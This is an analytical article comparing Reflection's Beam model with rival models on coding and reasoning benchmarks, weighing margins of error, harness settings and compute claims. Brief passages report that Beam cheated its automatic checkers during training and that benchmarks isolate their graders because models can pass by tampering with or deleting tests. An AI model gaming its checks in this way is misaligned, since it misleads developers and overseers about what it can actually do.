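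OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July without naming a replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI had rejected both SWE-bench tests by the time Reflection published Beam's scores in October, and some developers had already moved to newer tests such as DeepSWE.

### Whether the lead over GLM-5.2 means much

Beam's 3.4-point lead on SWE-bench Pro equals about 25 tasks, if both scores come from the 731 public tasks. The margin of error on the gap is then about 4.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in six.

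A task-by-task comparison could show whether a lead of 25 tasks is larger than its margin of error. It would be if Beam and GLM-5.2 had different outcomes on fewer than about 160 of the 731 tasks. That is quite possible for two models of similar ability, but the published totals don't show how many outcomes differed.

The two scores probably also come from different testers. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's score of 62.1 when it launched the model in June (Ineza, 2026, *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs*), and Reflection seems to have copied that score and compared it with its own test of Beam. Each company would have chosen a harness and settings that suited its model. On Terminal-Bench, changing only the harness moved GLM-5.2's score by 1.7 points, which is half the gap between the two scores here.

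The broken tasks make the lead even harder to interpret, because there are at least 200 of them and only 25 tasks separate the models. A strict test favours whichever model happens to write code the way the original programmers did, and a lenient one can pass unfinished work. The broken tasks may affect both models equally, but a few dozen such cases could also produce the whole lead or hide a larger one.

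Pogorelec shows Beam and GLM-5.2 within a point of each other on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, where a model that was clearly better at coding should also lead. The SWE-bench Pro result makes it slightly more likely than not that Beam is better at tasks like Pro's, but it is weak evidence that Beam is better at coding in general. A company already using GLM-5.2 would need a stronger reason to switch.

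## Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well a model can do a job on a computer by typing commands. Its 89 tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security, a wider range than either SWE-bench test covers. Beam's score of 80.1 is close to GLM-5.2's but at least 8 points below those of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

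### How a task works

Each task has an instruction, a container, a time limit and a set of tests. A container is an isolated environment with the files and programs that the task needs, so every model starts from the same point and cannot damage anything outside it.

Vals AI, an independent testing company, includes one of the benchmark's task instructions on its results page, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The model has to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews, using a program called fastText, and save it as /app/model.bin. The classifier must take up less than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the model never sees.

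The model then runs rounds of commands in the container until it marks the task as finished or runs out of time. For the Yelp task, a model would probably look at a few reviews, convert the data to a format that fastText accepts, train a first classifier and test it on reviews it had set aside. The size limit makes this harder because a classifier that stores more words and phrases tends to be more accurate but takes up more space, so the first one that is accurate enough may be too big.

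The harness runs the tests on the final state of the container, so it doesn't matter which commands the model used. Every test has to pass, and a classifier with an accuracy of 0.65 that takes up 160 MB, for example, gets no credit.

### What version 2.1 fixed

Version 2.1 came out on 6 May 2026 with the same 89 tasks as version 2.0. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the project that maintains the test, 28 of those tasks needed repairs.

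Nine tasks relied on online resources that had changed since the developers built the benchmark. Another eight allowed too little time, memory or computing power for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Other tasks had instructions that did not match their tests. One required a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

Most models scored higher after the repairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 58.0 to 70.1 in the Claude Code harness, according to an archived copy of Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results. Scores from version 2.0 are therefore a poor comparison for Beam's 80.1.

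The order of the models changed much less than their scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs and had a reason to look hardest at tasks that its own models failed. But such a stable order makes it unlikely that the repairs favoured any one company by much.

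### The gaps in tasks

With 89 tasks, each one is worth about 1.12 points, so multiplying a gap in points by 0.89 converts it into tasks.

| Model | Published score | Lead over Beam in points | Lead over Beam in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Beam | 80.1 | – | – |

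The numbers of tasks are not whole because some of the scores, including Beam's, must be averages over several runs.

GLM-5.2 leads Beam by less than one task. One lucky or unlucky attempt could reverse that lead, so the two models are effectively tied on this test. But the margin of error on the gap is about 12 points for single runs, so one model could still be noticeably better at command-line work in general.

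Kimi K3's lead of about seven tasks is harder to explain by chance. Assuming the two scores are independent, two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in eight. A task-by-task comparison could give stronger evidence. Kimi K3 fails about 10 tasks and Beam about 18. If the two models differed on 14 tasks or fewer, the lead would exceed its 95 per cent margin. They would differ on only seven if Beam also failed every task Kimi K3 failed, and on about 24 if their failures were unrelated. The real number is probably in between, because some tasks are hard for every model.

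Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard has much smaller margins of error, 2 to 3 points per score. Each score is an average over five runs, and the margins probably cover only the randomness between runs, not the choice of tasks. By that standard, an 8-point lead is clear evidence that Kimi K3 does better on these 89 tasks, if both companies used similar settings. It would likely also do better on a new set of command-line tasks, though this is less certain.

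### Where the rivals' scores come from

Pogorelec's report that Reflection took its rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis and DataCurve is probably not true of every score in this row. Artificial Analysis ran all 89 tasks three times, for a total of 267 attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With 267 attempts, the possible scores closest to GLM-5.2's 81.0 are 80.9 and 81.3, and those closest to Kimi K3's 88.3 are 88.0 and 88.4. So both published scores more likely come from the models' makers.

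The public leaderboard cannot confirm any of these scores. The July version has 13 entries, and the only Chinese model is the older GLM-5.1, at 58.7. However, Vals AI tested all five Chinese rivals in Terminus-2, and the table shows its results beside the published scores. Pogorelec gives no published score for Qwen3.8-Max.

| Model | Published score | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 80.9 | −7.4 |
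| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.5 | −16.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2 | 71.5 | −16.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 67.8 | −13.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | 67.4 | – |

Every published score is higher than Vals AI's, by 7 to 17 points. Vals AI's set-up does not seem unusually harsh, because five American models have Terminus-2 scores both from Vals AI and on the July leaderboard, and the two scores differ by no more than 3 points for each model. The published scores probably come from more generous conditions.

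The harness alone cannot explain the difference for GLM-5.2, since both of its scores come from Terminus-2. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 85.0 in Ornith's table, 74.6 on the public leaderboard and 71.9 at Vals AI, all in Terminus-2. A higher effort setting or a longer time limit could account for part of such a gap. Artificial Analysis, for example, allowed at least two hours for every task, even if the task set a shorter limit. But time is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both took about 10 minutes per task at Vals AI, yet DeepSeek scored 16 points below its published result and Kimi K3 only 7 points below.

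Vals AI never tested Beam. It has stopped running version 2.1 on new models and last updated the results on 1 October, four days before Reflection announced Beam. The 12-point gap between Beam's 80.1 and Vals AI's 67.8 for GLM-5.2 is not a reliable comparison of the two models, because Reflection ran its own test and may have used settings as generous as the other makers did.

Vals AI's results are more useful for comparing the rivals with one another. If Beam really is about as good as GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.2 can stand in for it:

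| Model | Lead over GLM-5.2, published scores | Lead over GLM-5.2, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7.3 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | – | −0.4 |

Kimi K3's lead is even larger under common conditions, so Beam very likely trails it on this test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 also stay ahead, but by less. GLM-5.3's lead shrinks to about three tasks, so the evidence that Beam trails it is weaker than the published 8-point gap implies. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 differ by only one attempt over what appear to be three runs of each task. Reflection described Beam as approaching Qwen3.8-Max on coding and agentic tasks, and on this test Beam may already have caught up.

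Kimi K3 also cost less per task than GLM-5.2 in Vals AI's tests, at 34 cents against 43. Its tokens cost more, but it used about a third as many. Reflection makes the same kind of argument for Beam, so Kimi K3 may compete better with Beam on cost than its 104 billion active parameters suggest.

All of this depends on Beam's 80.1 and GLM-5.2's 81.0 being comparable, and the harness is the main reason to doubt that. Snorkel AI's copy of the results lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 77.3 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, but only 54.8 in Terminus-2, a difference of 20 tasks. Terminus-2 can also give the higher score. On the July leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4 in Terminus-2 and 66.3 in Google's Gemini CLI. If Reflection did not use Terminus-2, Beam could score well below 80.1 in it and would then trail GLM-5.2 too.

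### Why testers moved to version 4.0

Artificial Analysis now lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 as a legacy test and uses version 4.0 in its Intelligence Index, so its result for Beam is on 4.0. Vals AI has also switched to version 4.0.

Version 2.1 had become so easy that it could no longer separate the best models. Since the repairs, at least one model has solved every task, and going by its published score, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fails only about eight of the 89.

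The project first built version 3.0, a harder set of tasks. Claude Opus 5 has the best score on it in Snorkel AI's listing, at 42.7 per cent. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench repaired 19 of those tasks and removed eight others. Two of the eight had become too easy, which the developers defined as every latest-generation model solving the task in all five attempts. Another two had solutions publicly available online. Models refused to attempt two more, and the last two had faults that the developers could not fix.

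The remaining 66 tasks are much harder than those in 2.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6 on version 2.1 at Vals AI, but 64.8 on version 4.0 in Snorkel AI's listing, the highest score there. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model than the one on Reflection's scorecard, is third with 60.9.

The time limit, however, is more generous. Every task in 4.0 allows eight hours, because the developers wanted scores to depend on ability and not on server speed. The best models now rarely run out of time. Artificial Analysis also doubled the number of steps it allows, from 250 to 500, and replaced Terminus-2 with a simpler harness called mini-swe-agent, which never shortens or summarises the record of earlier steps. On long tasks, a model therefore has to process a growing transcript.

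Artificial Analysis runs the tests for 4.0 in a separate container that the model cannot reach, so a model cannot pass by tampering with them. This protection is relevant to Beam because Reflection had to keep blocking new ways Beam cheated its automatic checkers during training.

Version 4.0's harder tasks spread the models' scores further apart, but they don't make small gaps any easier to interpret. There are 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points, so a gap of one or two points is about one task. A score of 60 from a single run has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 8 for Beam's 80.1 on version 2.1.

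## Scores on DeepSWE v1.1

DeepSWE v1.1 tests whether a model can make a substantial change to a real software project when nobody has published a solution. Beam scored 44.4, little more than half its score on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.2 scored 44.0, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored far higher.

Datacurve released the benchmark in late May 2026. The company is a startup that sells coding data and training environments to AI labs, according to AI Engineer's *Datacurve*. The benchmark is unrelated to the 2025 open coding model also called DeepSWE, which scored 59 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, according to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025).

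### How a task works

DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Epoch AI explains that the tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects. SWE-bench tasks, by contrast, come from fixes that programmers had already published.

The model receives a description of the change and a copy of the project. It works in a container without internet access and commits its changes to the project's version history. The harness then copies the changes into a fresh container and runs hidden tests.

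According to the dataset's page on Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, those tests accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names or structure its code uses. The Pylint test in SWE-bench Verified that requires a function called get_annotation would reject a correct solution that used another name.

Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, the simple harness that Artificial Analysis also uses for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Every model attempts each task four times, and its score is the percentage of attempts that pass. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but a server error does not.

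Attempts at DeepSWE tasks are long. On the June leaderboard in *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve's post about the new version, the eight models averaged between 70 and 149 steps per task and wrote between 46,000 and 276,000 tokens.

### What version 1.1 changed

Version 1.1 has the same tasks as version 1, but Datacurve moved the grading out of the container where the model works. This means a model can no longer pass by altering the software that runs the tests. The harness also records every test by name, so a deleted test shows up as missing.

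Datacurve also removed some unreliable tests and repaired tasks that had broken when outside software changed.

Version 1.1 also deletes the later entries in each project's history, which models could read in version 1. If the project's own programmers had since added a similar feature, a model could have copied their code. Datacurve searched the projects as they stood on 5 June and found no such case. Epoch AI takes the same precaution when it runs SWE-bench Verified, where the later history does contain the answer.

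Datacurve published scores on both versions for ten combinations of model and effort setting. The average change was 3.3 points, and the largest was for Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium effort, which rose from 28 to 37. The order at the top stayed the same.

### Beam and the Chinese models

All but one of the scores in the table come from Reflection's scorecard, as Pogorelec reports them. The other comes from Datacurve's leaderboard of 22 September, as LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists it.

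| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Where the score appears |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.2 | Reflection's scorecard |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | Datacurve's leaderboard |
| Beam | 44.4 | Reflection's scorecard |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0 | Reflection's scorecard |

Each task is worth about 0.9 points, so Beam leads GLM-5.2 by less than half a task. The two models are effectively tied, as they are on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The effort setting alone can change a model's score by far more than this gap. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 54 at medium effort and 67 at its highest setting.

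Kimi K3 leads Beam by about 27 tasks (24 points) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by about 34 (30 points). For single runs on 113 tasks, the margin of error on either gap is about 12 points, so chance cannot explain these leads.

No model in the table has scores from both Reflection and Datacurve, so the table doesn't show whether their results differ. DeepSeek's 74.2 may not be from Datacurve, because the highest score that LLM Reference attributes to Datacurve's September leaderboard is 74.1, for GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference also lists a 74.2, recorded on 10 September at maximum effort. That score has no named tester and is probably DeepSeek's own result.

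DeepSeek's published Terminal-Bench score was 16 points above the one Vals AI measured. If its DeepSWE score were too high by the same amount, DeepSeek would still lead Beam by about 14 points, slightly more than the margin of error. Kimi K3's lead over Beam is more certain because Datacurve ran that test itself.

Pogorelec gives no DeepSWE score for GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.8-Max. According to Park, GLM-5.3 beat Beam in every scorecard row they shared, so any DeepSWE score listed there for GLM-5.3 must be above Beam's 44.4. The closest evidence for Qwen3.8-Max is Alibaba's own score of 58.7 for Qwen3.8-Flash, also in mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.8-Max is presumably stronger than Flash, which would put it at least 14 points ahead of Beam. Reflection's description of Beam as approaching Qwen3.8-Max looks doubtful on this test.

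The highest score as of November 2026 is 79.0, which Meta reported for Muse Wonder. Google reported 77.9 for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic reported 74.3 for Claude Fable 5.2. On Datacurve's June leaderboard, Beam would have come between Gemini 3.5 Flash at 37 and GPT-5.4 at 52, behind several models that were already available four months before Beam was announced.

### Whether the order changes from SWE-bench Verified

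Several older models have scores on both tests. Two of the DeepSWE scores below come from Datacurve's original leaderboard for version 1, so they could differ from version 1.1 scores by a few points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 59 |
| Beam | 80.9 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 28 (version 1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 12 |
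| MiniMax M3 | 80.5 | 20 (version 1) |

The models rank in the same order on DeepSWE as on SWE-bench Verified, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3, which were 0.1 points apart on Verified, swap places. The bottom four models are within half a point of each other on Verified but spread over 32 points on DeepSWE. When DeepSWE came out, VentureBeat reported that leading models with similar scores on SWE-bench Pro were also much further apart on the new test.

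Beam scored 36.5 points lower on DeepSWE v1.1 than on Verified, while the three models that tied with it on Verified dropped by 53 to 69 points. Beam is clearly better than those models at long coding tasks, a difference that doesn't show up in the Verified scores.

### Why Beam scores 81 on one test and 44 on the other

Longer tasks could produce a drop of this size without any other cause. Suppose a model has the same chance s of avoiding a fatal mistake at every step. It then completes a task of n steps with probability sⁿ. If a typical Verified task takes n steps and a typical DeepSWE task takes k times as many, then:

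sⁿ = 0.809 and sᵏⁿ = 0.444

k = ln 0.444 / ln 0.809 ≈ 3.8

So a model that solves 80.9 per cent of the shorter tasks would solve 44.4 per cent of tasks 3.8 times as long, even if each step were no harder. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and undo their mistakes. But a ratio of about four is plausible because some Verified fixes, like the Django one, change only two lines.

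DeepSWE also has relatively few tasks about locating bugs, which is much of what SWE-bench Verified tests. A model that is good at finding faults in existing code may be worse at building something new.

Unfair grading explains much less. Muse Wonder scored 79.0, so at least 79 per cent of the tasks can be passed. Tests that reject every correct solution could therefore account for at most 21 of the 55.6 points that Beam loses. Raising reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting also adds 13 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning would not help much if most failures came from tests that demanded details no one could work out.

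DeepSWE's grading may still be strict in a fairer sense, since omitting one requirement can fail the whole attempt. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) of Datacurve lists omitted requirements among the model weaknesses that the benchmark exposes. This is partly another effect of length, because a long description gives a model more requirements to omit.

Contamination probably contributes too, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Imagine that the two tests were equally hard and that Beam could solve 44.4 per cent of unfamiliar tasks on either. To reach 80.9 on Verified, it would have to know the answers to a share m of the tasks in advance:

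m + (1 − m) × 0.444 = 0.809

This gives m ≈ 0.66, or about 328 of the 500 tasks. Memorization on that scale would be surprising, and the tests are not equally hard. Less memorization could still have added several points to Beam's Verified score.

### Criticism of DeepSWE

The AI news site clawdbytes (2026) pointed out that DeepSWE includes no C++ or Java, although both are widely used. Beam's score of 44.4 is therefore little guide to its performance in either language. The site also criticised an analysis that Datacurve published with the benchmark, in which a language model, not human reviewers, judged about 90 attempts per benchmark. This weakens Datacurve's claims about how reliable its grading is compared with that of other benchmarks, but it does not affect the leaderboard scores, which come from running the hidden tests.

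Datacurve also has a commercial interest, as clawdbytes notes. It sells training data for long tasks, so it benefits from a benchmark that shows models struggling with them. However, Datacurve has published the tasks, the harness and full records of the models' attempts, so anyone can check them for faults.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, an outside analysis of the results, covers 36,289 graded attempts. It fits a simple statistical model with one number for each AI model's ability and one for each task's difficulty. Given one successful and one failed attempt that were not used to fit it, the statistical model gives the successful one a higher chance of success about 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The grading is therefore far from random, but this does not show that the test is fair.

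Making the dataset public also has a drawback, because it includes a reference solution for every task. Datacurve released it more than two months before the latest possible start of Beam's training. Writing the tasks from scratch kept the answers out of earlier models' training data, but any later model may have trained on them.

Some scores have risen quickly since then. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8 on version 1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 74.2 by the autumn. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 31 in June, and Kimi K3 scored 68.5 in September. Much of the increase is probably real progress, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 also beat Beam on Terminal-Bench. But labs may also have trained on DeepSWE or on similar tasks, some perhaps bought from Datacurve. Beam could therefore be less far behind on a company's private code than its DeepSWE score suggests.

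Any such distortion would also reach Reflection's claim about inference compute, because Reflection used Datacurve's scores for rival models in that comparison.

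## Reasoning scores and the claim of lower inference compute

In October, Reflection claimed that Beam scores about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests while using three to four times less inference compute. Beam matches GLM-5.2 on one of these tests, GPQA Diamond, but is clearly behind on Humanity's Last Exam. The compute figure is a rough estimate that applies much better to short questions than to long coding jobs.

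### Reasoning scores

Reasoning tests give a model a question with a known answer. There is no software project to change, so the score depends on what the model knows and how well it reasons. Reflection's October scorecard lists these results:

| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.2 | 40.5 | 46.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5 | 91.2 | 93.5 |

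Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions, written by specialists in fields from mathematics to classics. "Without tools" means the model cannot search the web or run code. About one question in seven includes an image, which leaves roughly 2,150 for a text-only model like Beam. With that many questions, the gap between Beam and GLM-5.2 has a margin of error of about 3 points. GLM-5.2 leads by 4.3 points, so calling the scores "comparable" is generous. Kimi K3 is almost 11 points ahead of Beam.

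GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. GLM-5.2 leads Beam by only one or two questions, and Kimi K3 leads Beam by only six. Beam is comparable to GLM-5.2 on this test, but the test has too few questions, and is too easy for these models, to be strong evidence of which is better.

Whether Beam or GLM-5.2 scores higher on GPQA Diamond also depends on who ran the test. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 89, below Beam's 90.5. The same article lists GLM-5.2 at 78 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 81.0 on Reflection's scorecard. Both differences are puzzling because Pogorelec reports that Reflection took its rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis and DataCurve.

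CritPt consists of about 70 unpublished research problems in physics. GLM-5.2 solved 21 per cent of them in Artificial Analysis's tests, up from about 5 per cent for GLM-5.1. Pogorelec gives no CritPt score for Beam, but the test is so small that almost any plausible score would count as comparable to GLM-5.2's. If each model ran the test once, the gap would exceed its margin of error only if Beam scored below about 10 per cent or above about 35 per cent.

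Future comparisons will probably use different tests. Artificial Analysis has replaced Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt in its Intelligence Index with newer versions, HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2, and has dropped GPQA Diamond.

### How Reflection estimates compute

Pogorelec reports the formula behind the claim:

compute = 2 × active parameters × average tokens written

The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Beam therefore needs about 46.8 billion operations to write a token (2 × 23.4 billion), and GLM-5.2 needs 80 billion (2 × 40 billion). That makes a GLM-5.2 token about 1.7 times as expensive to compute. To reach a factor of three or four, Beam also has to write fewer tokens:

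3 / 1.71 ≈ 1.8 and 4 / 1.71 ≈ 2.3

In other words, the claim holds if GLM-5.2 writes 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens as Beam for the same questions.

Artificial Analysis publishes the average number of tokens models generate per task in its Intelligence Index, which mixes reasoning questions with agentic work. The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from an August article by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the others come from its June article on GLM-5.2. The last row shows the average Beam would need on the same tasks for Reflection's claim to hold.

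| Model | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 43,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24,000 |
| Beam, if the claim holds | 18,000 to 25,000 |

An average in that range is plausible, since MiniMax-M3 already achieves it. But the table also shows that GLM-5.2 writes unusually long answers. GLM-5.1 is the same size and writes 40 per cent fewer tokens, so the same Beam would use only about 1.8 to 2.4 times less compute than GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 is still the fairer comparison because GLM-5.1 is a weaker model, but much of the factor of three to four comes from the length of GLM-5.2's answers.

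The average number of tokens per task also depends on how the tester combines the tests. GLM-5.2 used 140 million tokens to run the whole index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max)*, and GLM-5.3 used 170 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. GLM-5.3 used about a fifth more tokens in total, but its average per task is slightly lower, probably because the average gives some tests more weight than others.

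### Comparing models at the same score

Saving compute is only impressive if the model doesn't lose much accuracy. The "(max)" in the title of Artificial Analysis's GLM-5.2 page refers to the highest effort setting, where a model writes the most tokens to gain the last few points of its score.

Beam is 4.3 points behind GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. At a lower effort setting, GLM-5.2 might match Beam's score of about 36 with far fewer tokens. If it wrote only 1.2 times as many tokens as Beam, Beam's compute advantage would shrink to a factor of about two. A fair test would run GLM-5.2 at several effort settings and compare the two models' compute where their scores are equal.

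Reflection's chart of scores against tokens partly provides such a comparison. According to Marshall, the chart includes Beam, GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta. It does not include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the most important omission, because it uses only 16 billion active parameters to write a token. By Reflection's formula, Beam needs less compute only if it writes fewer than about 68 tokens for every 100 that DeepSeek's model writes. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He cited an early comment from Artificial Analysis that Beam would probably be among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. But that comparison is with models of similar ability,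 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores much higher on coding, so Beam could be efficient for its level and still be a worse choice.

Reflection's claim about inference compute became less specific in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* claims that Beam uses three to four times less inference compute than "many models of its class", whereas the October claim named GLM-5.2. The introduction also says that Beam approaches Qwen3.8-Max on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents. In its October post, Reflection compared Beam with Qwen3.8-Max in this way on coding and agentic tasks in general.

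### What the formula leaves out

Reflection says its estimate is approximate and doesn't measure inference cost. Pogorelec notes that the formula leaves out the computation for reading the prompt, the computation for attention and the overhead of serving the model. These matter little for a GPQA question, where the prompt is a paragraph and the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning. A coding agent, by contrast, often reads many times more text than it writes, including source files, test results and error messages.

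Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens to complete a task, and that Beam writes 20,000 tokens while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each write 40,000. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, except that DeepSeek's model uses only 8 billion active parameters when it reads. The table gives the resulting compute in quadrillions of operations, assuming the server saves its work and so processes each token only once.

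| Model | Writing only | Reading and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.3 | 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 uses 3.4 times as much inference compute as Beam if only the tokens written are counted, which is within the range that Reflection claims. The ratio falls to 1.9 when the tokens read are included. The more an agent reads, the closer the ratio gets to 1.7, the ratio of active parameters, because writing fewer tokens doesn't reduce the compute needed for reading.

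The comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changes even more, since Beam uses less compute for writing but more than twice as much for the whole task. The token counts here are invented, but a coding agent that reads a lot will need less compute with DeepSeek's model unless it reads far fewer tokens with Beam.

The number of active parameters also doesn't reflect the work of attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. This work grows with the length of the text, while the number of active parameters stays the same. Beam limits the growth by restricting attention to the most recent 512 tokens in about five of every six layers. The remaining layers, about nine of the 52, cover the whole text.

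The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough detail to estimate the cost. Each layer has 48 attention heads that each work with 128 numbers, or 6,144 in total. Comparing a token with one earlier token takes a multiplication and an addition for each of those numbers, and so does combining the information from it. For a text of L tokens, the nine layers that cover the whole text therefore need roughly:

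4 × 6,144 × 9 × L ≈ 221,000 × L operations per new token

At 100,000 tokens, attention takes about 22 billion operations, which adds nearly half to the 46.8 billion that Reflection's formula counts. At a little over 200,000 tokens, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined. At Beam's limit of 1 million tokens, the actual total is more than five times the formula's figure.

This omission doesn't necessarily favour Beam over GLM-5.2. Without the short-range layers, Beam's attention would need almost six times as much compute on long texts, and the formula leaves out that saving. But Z.ai's GLM-5 models also limit this compute, with sparse attention, in which a token attends only to a selected set of earlier tokens. A comparison would need measurements on the same hardware.

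Long texts also use up memory. The server stores numbers for each token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process old tokens again. For Beam, the cache for a full 1-million-token text takes roughly 35 gigabytes at two bytes per number, on top of the model itself, and every user with a long session needs a separate cache. Fireworks AI, which hosts GLM-5.2, says that at 1 million tokens, memory for the cache and the work of coordinating the chips are bigger limits than computation. Two models that use the same compute can therefore cost very different amounts to run.

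Compute and cost can also differ because Beam uses a 1.93-billion-parameter drafter, which proposes tokens for Beam to check. The tokens Beam rejects take extra computation, so its compute is slightly higher than the formula's estimate. The drafter can still make Beam faster and cheaper to serve, because checking several tokens at once makes better use of the GPUs.

### Training a model to write less

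Reflection got shorter answers by penalising unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this "naively", the model "will just learn to not solve the task", since writing very little is easier than solving it.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a correct solution earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 points. A model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a hard task if it writes 40,000 tokens, so the average reward for trying is:

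0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10

A model that gives up after a few words scores about zero, which is better. Training strengthens whatever scores higher, so the model learns to give up on hard tasks and stops making the attempts that could have taught it to solve them.

Antonoglou said that Reflection avoided this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which the model learns both to solve tasks and to be brief. In the example, once the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time using 30,000 tokens, its average reward is 0.40, so trying is better than giving up. But more training only helps if the model keeps trying long enough to improve. Reflection's decision to remove tasks that were too hard for Beam probably helped, because those are the tasks where giving up has the greatest advantage over trying.

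A better-designed penalty can also remove the incentive to give up. Moonshot AI used one for an earlier model, which it described in the *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025). The training software compared the lengths of several attempts at the same problem and gave each one a bonus or penalty:

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest attempt gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5, but a wrong answer never gets more than zero, however short it is. Moonshot also began training without the length penalty so that the model learned to solve problems first.

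When asked what Beam lost by writing less, Antonoglou answered, "You don't give up anything." Moonshot's results give reason to doubt this. The short-answer version of its Kimi k1.5 scored 60.8 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 77.5 for the long-answer version. The gap was much smaller on MATH 500, an easier test, where the short-answer version scored 94.6 and the long-answer version 96.2.

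Beam's results against GLM-5.2 look similar. Beam ties it on GPQA Diamond and trails it on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The penalty may have caused the deficit, but Beam is also a smaller model and might store less knowledge. To find out, Reflection would have to train a second Beam without the penalty and compare the two.

### Prices for tokens and tasks

Most customers pay a hosting company for each token, so they care about the price of a finished task. In Marshall's example, Model A uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug at $1 per million tokens, so the fix costs 3 cents. Model B costs $2 per million tokens but uses only 10,000, so the same fix costs 2 cents.

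Hosts usually charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens and are the most recent available for each model. The prices for GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and those for DeepSeek V4 Flash come from Willison (2026).

| Model | Input | Output | Date |
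|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | June 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.40 | 4.40 | August 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | 1.25 | 4.25 | October 2026 |
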